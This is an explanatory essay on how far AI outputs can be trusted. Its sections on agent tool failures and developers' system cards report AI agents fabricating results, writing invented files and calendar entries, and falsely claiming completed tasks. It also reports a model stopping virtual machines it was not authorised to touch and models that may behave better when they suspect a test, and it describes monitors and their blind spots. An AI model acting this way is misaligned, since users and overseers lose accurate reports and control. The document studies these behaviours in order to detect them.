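| Average reliability rating (out of 7) | 5.8 | 4.8 | 3.9 |

Participants flagged 4.9 times as many claims, including matters of opinion, with the summary as with one description. That ratio doesn't measure how much better they were at finding errors, because nine descriptions contain more claims, and so more errors, than one. They flagged more claims without becoming less accurate, as 78% of the factual claims they flagged were unreliable with one description and 88% with the summary. The images were deliberately difficult, so the fall in the reliability rating was probably justified here but might not be for easier images.

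Inconsistencies prompted nearly all the flags in the summary condition (112 of 118), but they sometimes misled people. One participant doubted a correct statement about Romania on a map because it appeared in only some of the models' outputs. A good summary should clearly distinguish outputs that omit a detail from outputs that contradict it.

Agreement between models is strong evidence only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose three models each answer a yes-or-no question about a picture correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, a unanimous answer is right 98% of the time. Now suppose half of each model's errors come from pictures that mislead all three, such as a reflection that looks like an open door. Each model is still right 80% of the time, but a unanimous answer is right only 86% of the time.

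Real models share weaknesses. Guo and colleagues sorted failures on their tasks into eleven causes, such as missing a decisive visual cue. On tasks that at least five models failed, typically 80% of the failures had the same cause. The models' errors are therefore far from independent, though 80% isn't the rate at which they agree on a wrong answer, because two models can fail for the same reason and give different answers.

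Asking one model repeatedly is even weaker. It exposes random variation, such as a shirt that is navy in one answer and black in the next, but not a mistake the model makes every time. It also reveals little about mirages. If the image is missing, every answer comes from the same question and the same expectations, so the answers may agree perfectly. Miah and colleagues tried to tell suitable images from unsuitable ones by how much a model's answers varied over repeated runs. Given one of each, the method picked the suitable one about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Measuring variation across rewordings of the question instead gave 55%.

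A second photograph from another angle can remove a reflection that would have led every model to the wrong answer. Touching the door is better because the result doesn't depend on the lighting or the models' training.

### Transcripts and deleted recordings

Speech recognition software can also report things that are not in its input. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues tested a 2023 version of OpenAI's Whisper and found that about 1% of its transcripts of short recordings contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. About 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they introduced violence or false associations. Invented text was more common for people whose speech contained long pauses. During a pause, as with a missing image, the software has to produce text with little or nothing to base it on.

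A rate of 1% per recording adds up over a long conversation. If software transcribed a consultation in 60 pieces, each with an independent 1% chance of containing invented text, the chance of at least one invented passage would be 45%. Newer systems may do better than Whisper, but nearly half of the AI medical scribes that Ontario approved fabricated content when tested.

An AI scribe usually turns the recording into a transcript and the transcript into a note. A grounding check that compares the note with the transcript can catch errors from the second step but not the first. If the transcript contains an invented sentence about an allergy, a note that repeats it will pass. To catch that error, someone has to listen to the recording, or a different speech recogniser has to transcribe it again. Two recognisers are unlikely to invent the same sentence to fill a pause, so comparing their transcripts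 should expose many inventions. The comparison would be less useful for a mumbled drug name, which both might mistake for the same common drug.

These checks are possible only while the recording exists. Under UCLA Health's 14-day limit, a patient who first reads the note at a follow-up appointment three weeks later cannot have it compared with the audio. A hospital could improve on this while keeping the 14-day limit for most visits. The doctor could replay the passages about drugs and allergies before signing the note, and the hospital could suspend deletion if the patient questions the note, though the patient would need to receive it within the 14 days.

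## Claims about tool results and completed actions

In April 2025, the research lab Transluce reported that OpenAI's o3 model had claimed to run code on a laptop it did not have. Agents now run code, book flights and issue refunds, so a false report of such an action is harder to dismiss, because the agent could have done it. But the user can usually check the report against an outside record. An airline, for example, can confirm whether a flight booking exists.

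### What agents report when a tool fails

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately broke agents' tools and compared the agents' answers with the truth. They wrote 30 tasks that needed two to seven tool calls each, using real files, databases and a local web server. They injected one of nine kinds of fault into each run. Time-outs, network errors and locked databases were temporary, and each retry had a 50% chance of working. The other six kinds persisted, but they designed every task with a way around the fault.

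Four agents attempted each task three times under each applicable fault, for a total of 2,100 runs. A run counted as a fabrication if the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported result, and as an honest failure if the agent reported the problem or gave no result.

| Agent | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Share of stated results that were correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 42% |
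| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 92% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 77% |
| All | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% | 72% |

The last column, calculated from the others, is the predictive value of a stated result after a fault. Claude Haiku recovered almost as often as DeepSeek, but when it failed to recover, it fabricated a result about half the time, while DeepSeek did so about one time in six. A user who saw only the answers would therefore have more reason to believe DeepSeek's.

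These rates apply only to runs with a fault. If one task in 50 had a fault, the average fabrication rate of 17.3% would mean about one fabrication in every 290 tasks.

The kind of fault made a large difference:

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Truncated data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Garbled output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission refused | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
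| Time-out | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Program stopped with an error | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| File not found | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Agents rarely got the right answer when a tool refused them access, but they usually admitted it. Among runs that went wrong, 16% of those with a refusal ended in a fabrication, compared with 63% of those with truncated data. The true figure for truncated data is probably higher, because in 84 of the 307 runs where truncation was triggered, there was nothing to cut.

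Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the fault matters more than the model. The fault explained about 6% of the variation in fabrication and the model about 4%, a ratio of 1.6, so neither predicts very well what an agent will do in a particular run. Even DeepSeek, the most reliable of the four models, fabricated in 27% of its runs with truncated data.

### Half the rows, the whole total

In one run, the agent had to report total revenue. The tool returned only half of the rows and gave no error message. The agent added up those rows and reported the "total revenue across all rows" as $32,000. The correct total was $48,750.

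Kaynar and colleagues call this *silent ingestion*, meaning that the agent accepts damaged data when it first receives them and bases its answer on them. Their results count against another explanation they considered, that agents retry a broken tool until they run out of steps and then make something up. Agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in only 7% of runs, compared with 21% for those that repeated it at most once. This comparison is not quite fair, because truncated data produce no visible failure to retry, so those runs all count as having few retries. Among the 609 runs with truncated or garbled data, agents repeated the damaged call at most once in 554. The other 55 runs were too few to show whether repeating it would have helped.

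A controlled experiment by Kaynar and colleagues gives better evidence. It kept the task, the tool and the timing of the fault the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when they got misleading partial data, 19.8% when they got a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when the tool refused. DeepSeek's rate fell from 25% with partial data to zero with a refusal. The smallest model fabricated about as often with partial data (37%) as with a refusal (33%), which suggests that it also made things up when it had nothing to work from.

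Writing out their reasoning helped the agents notice problems. Without it, they fabricated results in 25.6% of runs, up from 17.3%. The share of correct answers stayed the same, so the additional fabrications replaced honest failures.

### A monitor in four stages

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor that used a stronger model than any of the agents did. After an error appears, the monitor reviews each step and can send the agent advice, for example to stop repeating a call that will never work. When the agent submits its answer, the monitor checks it in four stages, the first three of which are ordinary code.

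1. Grounding: the code picks out the main values in the answer and rejects it if none of them appears in any tool's output.
2. Surfacing: if the answer contains no value to check, the code asks the agent to restate its result and checks that.
3. Recomputing: if the task asks for a sum, an average or a count, the code works it out from the rows the agent retrieved and rejects a mismatch. It does this before rejecting anything for lack of grounding, because a correct total need not appear in any tool's output.
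4. Drift: a language model checks whether the answer addresses the question the user asked.

An agent whose answer fails gets an explanation and one chance to revise, so a mistaken rejection need not cost a correct answer.

With the monitor, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, so the share of stated results that were correct rose from 72% to 84%. Some of the gain may come from the stronger model's advice rather than the final check, since the two Llama agents improved most. Claude Haiku fabricated less, but its rate of correct answers also fell by 5.7 percentage points.

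The $32,000 answer would pass all four stages because it is the correct sum of the rows the agent retrieved and it answers the question. The monitor reduced fabrication on truncated data only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and it never acted in 224 of those 324 runs because no error appeared to trigger it. To catch this mistake, a program would have to know how many rows to expect. Another gap is that the grounding stage rejects an answer only if none of its main values appears in the tools' output, so an answer with one genuine figure and several invented ones would pass that stage.

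An early version of the monitor had no such stages and only asked a language model whether the answer was invented. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. Kaynar and colleagues explain that the model was judging correctness, which it could not verify without access to the true total. An answer reached by a clever workaround can also look much like one the agent made up.

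The counts are also nearly equal partly because correct answers were common. If correct answers outnumbered fabricated ones by 2.6 to 1, as in the runs without a monitor, the model was about three times as likely to reject a given wrong answer as a given correct one.

### Invented files and unseen pages

Besides reporting wrong numbers, agents sometimes produce false evidence. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks that they could not complete as instructed. In some tasks, the agent had to find a document online, download it, save it under a given name and usually answer a question about it. Either the agent had no download tool or the document did not exist.

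| | No download tool | No such document |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agent did not report the failure | 72% | 61% |
| Agent saved an invented file | 22% | 45% |

These are averages over the 11 models. The invented files included medical records and policy reports, and agents analysed them as if they were the originals. A user who looked in the folder would find a file with the right name. The count leaves out any file that contained a hint that it was synthetic. GPT-5 often wrote synthetic files too, but it labelled them, so its rates of invention were only 5% and 0%.

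In other tasks, the agent could not open the file the user had named, but the same folder contained a readable file with a similar name. On average, agents answered from the wrong file without mentioning the switch 54% of the time, ranging from 2.5% for Llama-3.1-405B to 90% for GLM-4.5.

The required answer format affected how often the models reported a problem. Many of the tasks with unreadable or irrelevant files required a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left no room to report that the file wouldn't open. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three of the models, the share of runs that didn't mention the problem fell from 88–95% to 48–73%. A designer who needs a fixed format could at least include "could not read the file" as an option.

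*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes an agent that falsely claimed to have booked a flight and recorded the booking in a calendar. After the agent clicked the button to pay, the browser tool returned an instruction to take a snapshot to see what had changed. The agent only waited, then claimed to see a message that the payment had gone through. The next snapshot still showed the payment form. The agent clicked again, took no snapshot, and claimed to see the reservation details. Before telling the user that the booking was complete, it created two calendar events with flight numbers, times and the status "confirmed", so anyone who checked the calendar would have found the same false claim there.

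In the same evaluation, an agent handling a refund recognised that it must not reveal the customer's internal risk rating, but then listed the rating in a message to the customer. In its closing summary, the agent falsely stated that it had not revealed the rating.

### How often "done" is true

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often agents claim success when they have failed. The study used 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with eight models, and checked the final state of a database to see whether the agent had done the task. The agents failed 1,730 times. In 616 of these failures (36%), the agent said in its last message that the job was done, with phrases such as "your refund has been processed".

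If all 8,146 successful conversations also ended with such a claim, about 93% of the claims were true. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures, while Qwen3-Max-Thinking did so in 79%, often after reasoning at length about why the action should have worked.

False claims made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and about 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecoms, where the simulated user could also check the state of the system. Agents may make fewer false claims when someone else can check. But telecoms was the only such setting, with 15 false claims, and Advani warns that other differences between the tasks could explain the gap.

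Language models judging from the conversation were poor at spotting the false claims. The best model rated a false claim of success as more suspicious than a true one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving it the full task requirements did not help. The models took confident closing messages as evidence that the task was done.

A simple classifier based on word frequencies did better, at 83% when Advani tested it on tasks it had not seen. Advani also reports that when each flagged 10% of conversations, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found only 13%. These two figures are not comparable, because the published precision rates imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test conversations but nearly half of the judge's. When false successes make up half the total, flagging 10% of conversations can find at most about a fifth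 of them.

The classifier also depends on the vocabulary of the domain it was trained on. When Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, it did little better than the judges. Checking the database is more reliable than using the classifier or the judges, because the database shows whether a refund was recorded.

### Telling error from deception

Guo and colleagues call the behaviour in their tests "deception", but their definition does not require any intent. Let *g* be the user's goal, *τ* (tau) the full log of what the agent did and *R* its final report. Let Φ equal 1 if the task looks successful and 0 if it does not. Upward deception then occurs when

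Φ(*R*, *g*) > Φ(*τ*, *g*)

The report looks like a success even though the log shows a failure. The agent that reported $32,000 meets this definition, although nothing suggests it knew half the rows were missing.

In the ordinary sense, an agent deceives if it registers that a task failed and reports success to create a false impression. The log can show whether the agent registered the failure. In several of the cases Guo and colleagues describe, the agent's code had printed a line such as "Dose found: None" just before the agent stated a specific dose. The agent had the information, so it had not misread the file. It may still not have intended to mislead anyone. Language models learn from text written by people, who generally answer a question about a dose with a dose. The same explanation fits o3's claim to have used a laptop, since a person who had worked out the same figures might well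 have used one.

Halstead and Westover note that when an ordinary model claims to have done something beyond its abilities, it can be unclear whether the cause is hallucination, a wish to please or deliberate deception. They argue that a reasoning model's written reasoning often shows that the deception is intentional. Their example is o3-mini, which they told to carry out an algorithm exactly as written and report the result.

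Written reasoning that shows no sign of deception is much weaker evidence than reasoning that does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model is better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. *Section 4a*, a digest of Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, describes signs of concealment in the model's internal states during forbidden actions even when its written reasoning showed none.

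Another clue to whether an agent noticed a failure is whether telling it to be honest makes a difference, because it can only report what it has noticed. Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report unavailable data and never to invent a value. With this instruction, fabrication fell from 15% to 6% of runs when a permission was refused, but went from 38% to 40% when data was truncated. Guo and colleagues gave three models a similar instruction for tasks in which the file was unreadable or irrelevant, and the rate of unreported failures fell from 64–83% to 25–50%. So the agents had often noticed the refused permissions and unusable files but left them out of their reports, whether or not they meant to mislead, while they had mostly not noticed that data was truncated.

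Whether the agent made a mistake or is covering up a failure, a user with a single report to check should first look up the booking with the airline. An agent that made a mistake may correct it when asked to look again, but one that is covering up a failure may repeat the claim or point to a calendar entry or file that it wrote itself. A check should therefore use something the agent could not have written, such as the airline's page or the original publisher's copy of the document.

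Developers can use instructions and training to make an agent less likely to omit failures it notices, but when a tool truncates data, the tool has to report how much is missing.

### Tools that report success without acting

The agent may also pass on a false signal without knowing it is false. Many command-line programs ask a question before they act, such as whether to delete a file. The software that runs an agent's commands often closes the program's input, so the program can't receive a reply and uses its default. In *RECEIPT*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 156 such commands with the input closed. Eighteen of them (11.5%) did nothing but still returned a success code. Another 12 acted without the confirmation they would normally ask for.

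In one test, a script that was meant to update a database deleted it by default and returned a success code, and the agent reported that the rows were still there. A signed receipt would have recorded only the success code, not the deletion.

Yang and colleagues built Receipt, a tool that keeps the input open and tells the agent when a program is waiting for an answer. (It is unrelated to signed receipts for tool calls.) They tested it with five models on 15 tasks in which the agent had to answer a program's question before the requested action could happen. Over 225 runs, false claims of success fell from 34 with closed input to 9, and completed tasks rose from 153 to 176, with no change to the models. Because Yang and colleagues designed every task around such a question, false claims of this kind should be much rarer in ordinary work.

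They also used the logs from the runs with closed input to test a classifier of the kind Advani recommends. When it flagged 10% of the runs, it found only 6 of the 34 false successes.

### Actions that succeeded but looked like failures

Wrongly reporting that an action failed can do as much harm as wrongly reporting that it succeeded. Suppose a bank carries out a transfer but its reply gets lost. The agent gets the same time-out it would get if the request had never arrived. If it reports that the payment failed, the user may pay again, and if it retries the transfer itself, the money may be sent twice.

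When a tool call fails, the remedy is to check what it changed before retrying. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes software that sits between the agent and its tools and makes this check.

1. The developer defines what must be true if the action succeeded. For an invoice, a row must exist with the right invoice number and the right amount. Checking only that a row exists would let a half-written record pass.
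2. The software attaches an *idempotency key* to the request, an identifier that stays the same on every attempt, so that the receiving service can ignore repeats.
3. If the reply is missing or ambiguous, the software waits and then reads the current state.
4. If the condition holds, it reports success. If the condition fails, it retries with the same key. If the state is unclear, it waits and looks again.

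Suppose 100 payments time out, but 70 of them went through. An agent that always retries makes 70 double payments. If the agent first runs a check that finds 90% of the completed payments and never reports one that doesn't exist, the check finds 63 and the agent retries the other 37, making 7 double payments. A service that recognises the key would ignore those 7 retries as well. The check can miss a completed payment because many systems take a while to show a change, so the software waits before checking.

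Mansoor and colleagues tested their software in a simulator with one small Google model and two tasks, activating a customer's account and recording an invoice. At the highest fault rate, the software reduced the share of runs with a repeated action from 72% to 20% for the account task and from 76% to 20% for the invoice task. It also raised the share of runs that successfully activated the account from 64% to 100%. A fifth of those successful runs still repeated an action, so the measure of success evidently tolerated some duplicates.

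Each result rests on only 25 runs, and the comparison favours the new software because Mansoor and colleagues told the ordinary agent to retry without checking and to leave out the keys. A sensibly designed agent might already avoid some of the duplicates. In a separate test, checking without retrying did slightly better (about 80% success and 20% duplicates) than checking and then retrying (about 72% and 28%). This difference may be due to chance, but most of the benefit seems to come from the check.

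Sometimes the agent can't find out whether a payment went through, for instance because the bank's system is down. It should then report that it sent the payment but doesn't know the outcome. Saying the payment failed would be a guess, and the user needs to know not to pay again until the bank's records are available.

### What developers report about their own models

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives examples of false reports from the company's internal use of its models. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol decided to update a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified when it had not. In another case, the user had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. It could not find them where it looked, so it picked three others without asking and stopped the work running on them. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them might be lost.

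GPT-6 Astra appears to behave better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Misaligned behaviour covers much more than false reports, and flags are not confirmed cases, so this result can't be used to calculate how likely a task is to be done when the model says it is. OpenAI also cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

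For Claude Mythos Preview, *Section 4a* lists "dramatic reductions" in misleading claims about the model's own actions, in invented inputs and in important omissions. It also reports that in about 29% of the transcripts from behavioural audits, the model privately considered that it might be in a test. If a model reports more carefully when it suspects a test, its record will be better in audits than in ordinary use. A company can avoid this problem by checking a random sample of its agent's real reports against its own databases.

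## True reports that leave something out

A report can mislead without containing a false statement. Suppose a clinic keeps vaccines in a fridge that must stay between 2°C and 8°C, and a sensor signs a reading every hour:

| 01:00 | 02:00 | 03:00 | 04:00 | 05:00 | 06:00 | 07:00 | 08:00 | 09:00 | 10:00 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4.8 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 9.6 | 11.2 | 8.7 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

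An assistant reads a vaccine fridge's temperature log and writes that the fridge was at 4.8°C at 01:00, 5.0°C at 03:00 and 4.9°C at 10:00. A nurse who can't see the log would conclude that the vaccines stayed cold, although the assistant left out three readings in a row that were too warm.

The signatures are valid, all ten readings reached the model, and the log supports each of the three statements. Changing the 03:00 reading would change the report, so the report also depends on the readings it cites. The omission could be accidental, since someone who picked three readings at random would miss all the warm ones in 35 of the 120 possible choices, or 29% of the time. Even using every reading doesn't guarantee a fair report, because the average of all ten is 6.45°C, which is within the limits.

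*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, acknowledges this limit of the methods: a claim can be logically sound and still mislead, because readers infer more than the premises support. The nurse's false conclusion that the fridge stayed in range is not in the report, so a program that checks the report claim by claim never compares that conclusion with the log.

If the assistant had written "no reading was above 8°C", that would have been a claim about the whole log. A single reading above 8°C would refute it, but confirming it takes all ten readings and some evidence that there were only ten. "Nothing was found" is also a claim about the whole record. A signed receipt exposes it as false if the search did return something, but if the search covered only part of the record and returned nothing, the receipt will correctly show an empty result even when the unsearched part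 contains a match. It helps if the sensor numbers its readings, so that gaps are visible, and if ordinary code adds a line such as "10 of 10 readings received, 3 above 8°C, highest 11.2°C".

### How often AI summaries omit things

For a paper they posted in September 2026, Sim, Eiger and Kohno asked two consumer AI systems for factual, neutral summaries of two nearly identical animated clips in which a car hits a pedestrian. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), 19 of the 20 summaries did not mention the collision.

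Most of the evidence comes from hospitals. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), doctors compared 100 GPT-4 summaries with the original notes and found that 47% omitted relevant information and 42% contained invented information. Two omissions could have led to permanent harm. One summary left out that staff had activated the emergency procedure for a stroke, and another left out a measurement of eye pressure. Some of the inventions were a side effect of the study, because the model filled in details that the researchers had removed for privacy.

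In a ten-week pilot in 2025, doctors gave feedback on 100 discharge summaries from a system newer than GPT-4. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) reports omissions in 25% of them, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in only 2%. One summary correctly stated that a patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the patient had already finished the course of treatment, and that the tablets were a preventive measure for an unrelated condition. A reader would naturally assume that the tablets continued the treatment.

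Doctors can report only the omissions they notice. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) collected comments from ten doctors on 147 summaries. The comments mentioned missing information 46 times and hallucinations 5 times. For example, someone who hadn't read the notes could not have known that one note mentioned tests for a kidney transplant.

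People omit things too, and whether an AI or a person omits more appears to depend on the kind of document. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), reviewers rated 200 summaries without knowing who had written each one, and scored the AI's as less comprehensive than the doctors' (3.72 against 4.13 out of 5). But Northwestern's *AI outperforms doctors at summarizing complex cancer pathology reports* says that many AI models summarized pathology reports more completely than physicians did.

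A summary can also omit the words that limit a finding. If a treatment reduced pain in 60% of the participants in a trial, "the treatment reduces pain" is a broader claim. Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it dropped the quantity, moved from the past to the present tense, or turned a result into a recommendation. These are the numbers of generalised conclusions for 100 medical abstracts:

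| | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for three of these four models. Peters and Chin-Yee also state that AI summaries of full articles were nearly five times as likely as experts' summaries to generalise, but that figure is an odds ratio. If half of the experts' summaries generalised, that ratio would mean 83% of the AI summaries did, which is less than twice the share. Some of the changes are harmless, particularly changes of tense, and the models date from early 2025 or before.

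AI systems that do research can leave whole experiments out of their reports. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, found that two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, favoured experiments with good results on the test data when choosing what to report, even if the other results were weak. A useless method passes a test at the 5% significance level once in 20 tries on average, so a system that ran 20 such experiments would have at least one success to report 64% of the time. When Luo and colleagues had a language model check for this selective reporting and three other flaws, it was right 51% of the time when given only the paper the system wrote, about the same as guessing, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code.

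### Searching for what is missing

A program that looks for omissions has to start from the source and decide which facts the summary should contain. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a doctor would include in a summary. For a new patient, the system takes the 100 highest-ranked sentences, and a language model checks whether the AI's summary covers each one.

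Two doctors reviewed up to ten possible omissions that OmitEHR flagged in each of 25 summaries. On average, at least one doctor confirmed 5.6 per summary, compared with 3.3 for a system that used a language model to judge importance. Because the review stopped at ten per summary, neither figure is the total number of omissions. OmitEHR also learns doctors' habits, including bad ones, so it ranks a fact low if doctors usually leave it out, even for a patient to whom it matters.

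*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) changes one fact in the source, such as "three quarters" to "two thirds", and measures how much less probable the summary becomes. The probability should fall further if the summary mentions the fact. On 80 pairs of summaries, the method ranked a summary that omitted the fact as more suspicious than one that included it 76% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Correcting for the effect of merely rewording the source reduced this to 59% to 62%. Someone also has to specify which fact to test.

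Models have been worse at detecting missing text than added text. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could compare a document with an edited copy and list the lines missing from the copy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 67% on average, or 70% with extra reasoning. When the researchers inserted lines into poems instead, it scored nearly 100%. Putting a marker wherever a line was missing raised scores considerably. Those models are now old, but marking gaps takes little effort and also helps human readers.

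### When silence is evidence

A user may learn something from what a report leaves out. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that a sceptical listener can sometimes force a speaker to reveal everything, without checking for omissions.

Suppose vaccine depots each have a ten-reading log, and any number of in-range readings from 0 to 10 is equally likely. A depot can show its whole signed log or stay silent. Buyers pay €1 for each in-range reading they expect. If every depot stayed silent, buyers would expect five and pay €5, so depots with six or more would show their logs. Buyers would then expect less from the silent ones, and more depots would come forward:

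| In-range readings of silent depots | Price for a silent depot | Depots that now show their logs |
|---|---:|---|
| 0 to 10 | €5.00 | 6 to 10 |
| 0 to 5 | €2.50 | 3 to 5 |
| 0 to 2 | €1.00 | 2 |
| 0 or 1 | €0.50 | 1 |
| 0 | €0.00 | None |

Only the worst depot has nothing to gain by speaking, so its silence reveals its result too. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

The argument holds only if the buyer knows that the depot has the information. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) credits Dye (1985) with showing that, without this knowledge, a seller who is withholding information can look like one who has none. If one depot in ten had a broken sensor and no log, silence would be worth about €2.16, and depots with two or fewer in-range readings would stay silent. If half had broken sensors, silence would be worth about €4.06, and depots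 with four or fewer would stay silent.

The depot must also be able to prove that it has shown all its evidence. A user who sees three signed readings can't tell from them whether the sensor took three or ten. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), unravelling fails when the listener is unsure how much evidence the speaker has and the speaker cannot prove that there is no more.

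Proof must also take little money or time. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that small costs need not stop unravelling, but a depot with one in-range reading would never pay €1.20 to prove it. Adding a detail to a summary mostly takes up the reader's time. A summary has to leave out nearly everything, so most omissions are uninformative.

Whether depots show their logs also depends on how buyers can respond. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) examines listeners who choose among only a few actions. If buyers can only accept or refuse, and accept whenever they expect at least five in-range readings, they will accept every depot when all stay silent. No depot then has a reason to show its log.

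Finally, buyers know that depots want a high price, so they know a silent depot would want to hide anything that lowers it. An AI assistant often has no such motive, so its omissions are weaker evidence of bad news. A patient who assumed the worst about everything a summary left out would suspect many illnesses without good reason.

A user who doesn't know what the record could contain may not notice that a report leaves something out, and can't tell whether the assistant had the information or whether its evidence is complete. The nurse can become suspicious about the hours between 03:00 and 10:00 only if she knows that the sensor takes a reading every hour. A form with fixed fields, such as the number of readings expected and the highest value, would help because a blank field is visible, but it only works for omissions that its designer anticipated.

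### Choosing the one item to check

A user who can inspect only part of the record has to choose which part. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) study a listener who can check only one item after hearing from a speaker who always wants the listener to accept a request.

One of their examples applies to an assistant that recommends a care home. The home has had three inspections, and all eight combinations of passes and fails are equally likely. The user wants to accept the home only if it passed at least two, but has time to read only one report. If the user always reads the first report and accepts the home if it passed, they make a mistake in two of the eight combinations, an error rate of 25%. They accept a home that passed only the first inspection and reject one that failed only the first.

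The user can do better by asking the assistant to name two inspections the home passed, tossing a coin to choose one, and accepting if that report confirms the claim.

| Inspections passed | Chance of acceptance | Chance of a mistake |
|---|---:|---:|
| Two or three | 100% | 0% |
| Exactly one | 50% | 50% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

Three of the eight combinations have exactly one pass, so the error rate is 3 × 0.5 / 8, or about 19%.

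No other rule has a lower error rate. An assistant can make the same claim about a home that passed the first two inspections, one that passed only the first, and one that passed only the second. If the user accepts the honest claim after reading one report, they would also accept the claim about the home that passed only that inspection. The chances of a mistake for the three homes therefore add up to at least 1. The same holds for the other two pairs of inspections, and adding the three inequalities gives a total of at least 1.5 mistakes across the eight combinations.

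The coin has to be tossed after the assistant names the inspections, or the assistant could name the one the user is going to read. When two items must both be good, however, Glazer and Rubinstein's principle implies that tossing a coin is no better than always checking the item more likely to be bad.

### Random audits

In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, the listener cannot punish a lie, so the speaker always claims that the request is justified. With a penalty, occasional checks can deter false reports. Let *G* be what the reporter gains from a misleading report that nobody catches, *L* the loss if someone does, *q* the probability of an audit and *d* the probability that an audit detects the problem. Compared with an honest report, the misleading one brings an average gain of

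(1 − *qd*) × *G* − *qd* × *L*

which is negative when

*qd* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

To remove the incentive, the chance of getting caught must exceed 10% if the penalty is nine times the gain, and 50% if the penalty equals the gain. With no penalty, only certain detection removes the incentive.

When a report leaves something out, the chance that an audit catches the omission, *d*, depends on what the auditor reads. For the fridge report, an auditor who reads the whole log will always find the warm readings. If the penalty is nine times the gain, auditing slightly more than 10% of reports is then enough to deter the omission. An auditor who opens one reading at random will find a warm one 30% of the time, so with the same penalty they would have to audit more than a third of reports. An auditor who checks only the three readings in the report will never find the problem, so no penalty is large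 enough to deter it.

For a language model, a penalty is a low score during training rather than a fine, and it makes similar reports less likely in future. The formula then shows which kind of report earns the higher average score. Rare audits with huge penalties would balance the formula, but the model would learn from them erratically. If trainers audited 1% of reports, there would be a 37% chance of no audit in a run of 100. Training also rewards whatever the auditor fails to detect, so a model could learn to omit inconvenient facts if the people scoring it check only its stated claims. Once the model is in use and its parameters no longer change, an audit penalizes it only if developers use the result in further training.

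### An opponent who has read the record

A user could rely on a second AI system that has a reason to point out what the first one omits. In *debate*, two AI systems defend different answers and a judge picks one. If one system cites the fridge's 03:00 reading, the other can cite the 11.2°C reading at 06:00, so the nurse does not have to know what to ask for.

Researchers tested this with texts that the judge could not read. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the rules required debaters to quote word for word. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly, and the judge was told not to trust unverified quotations. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) used the same system.

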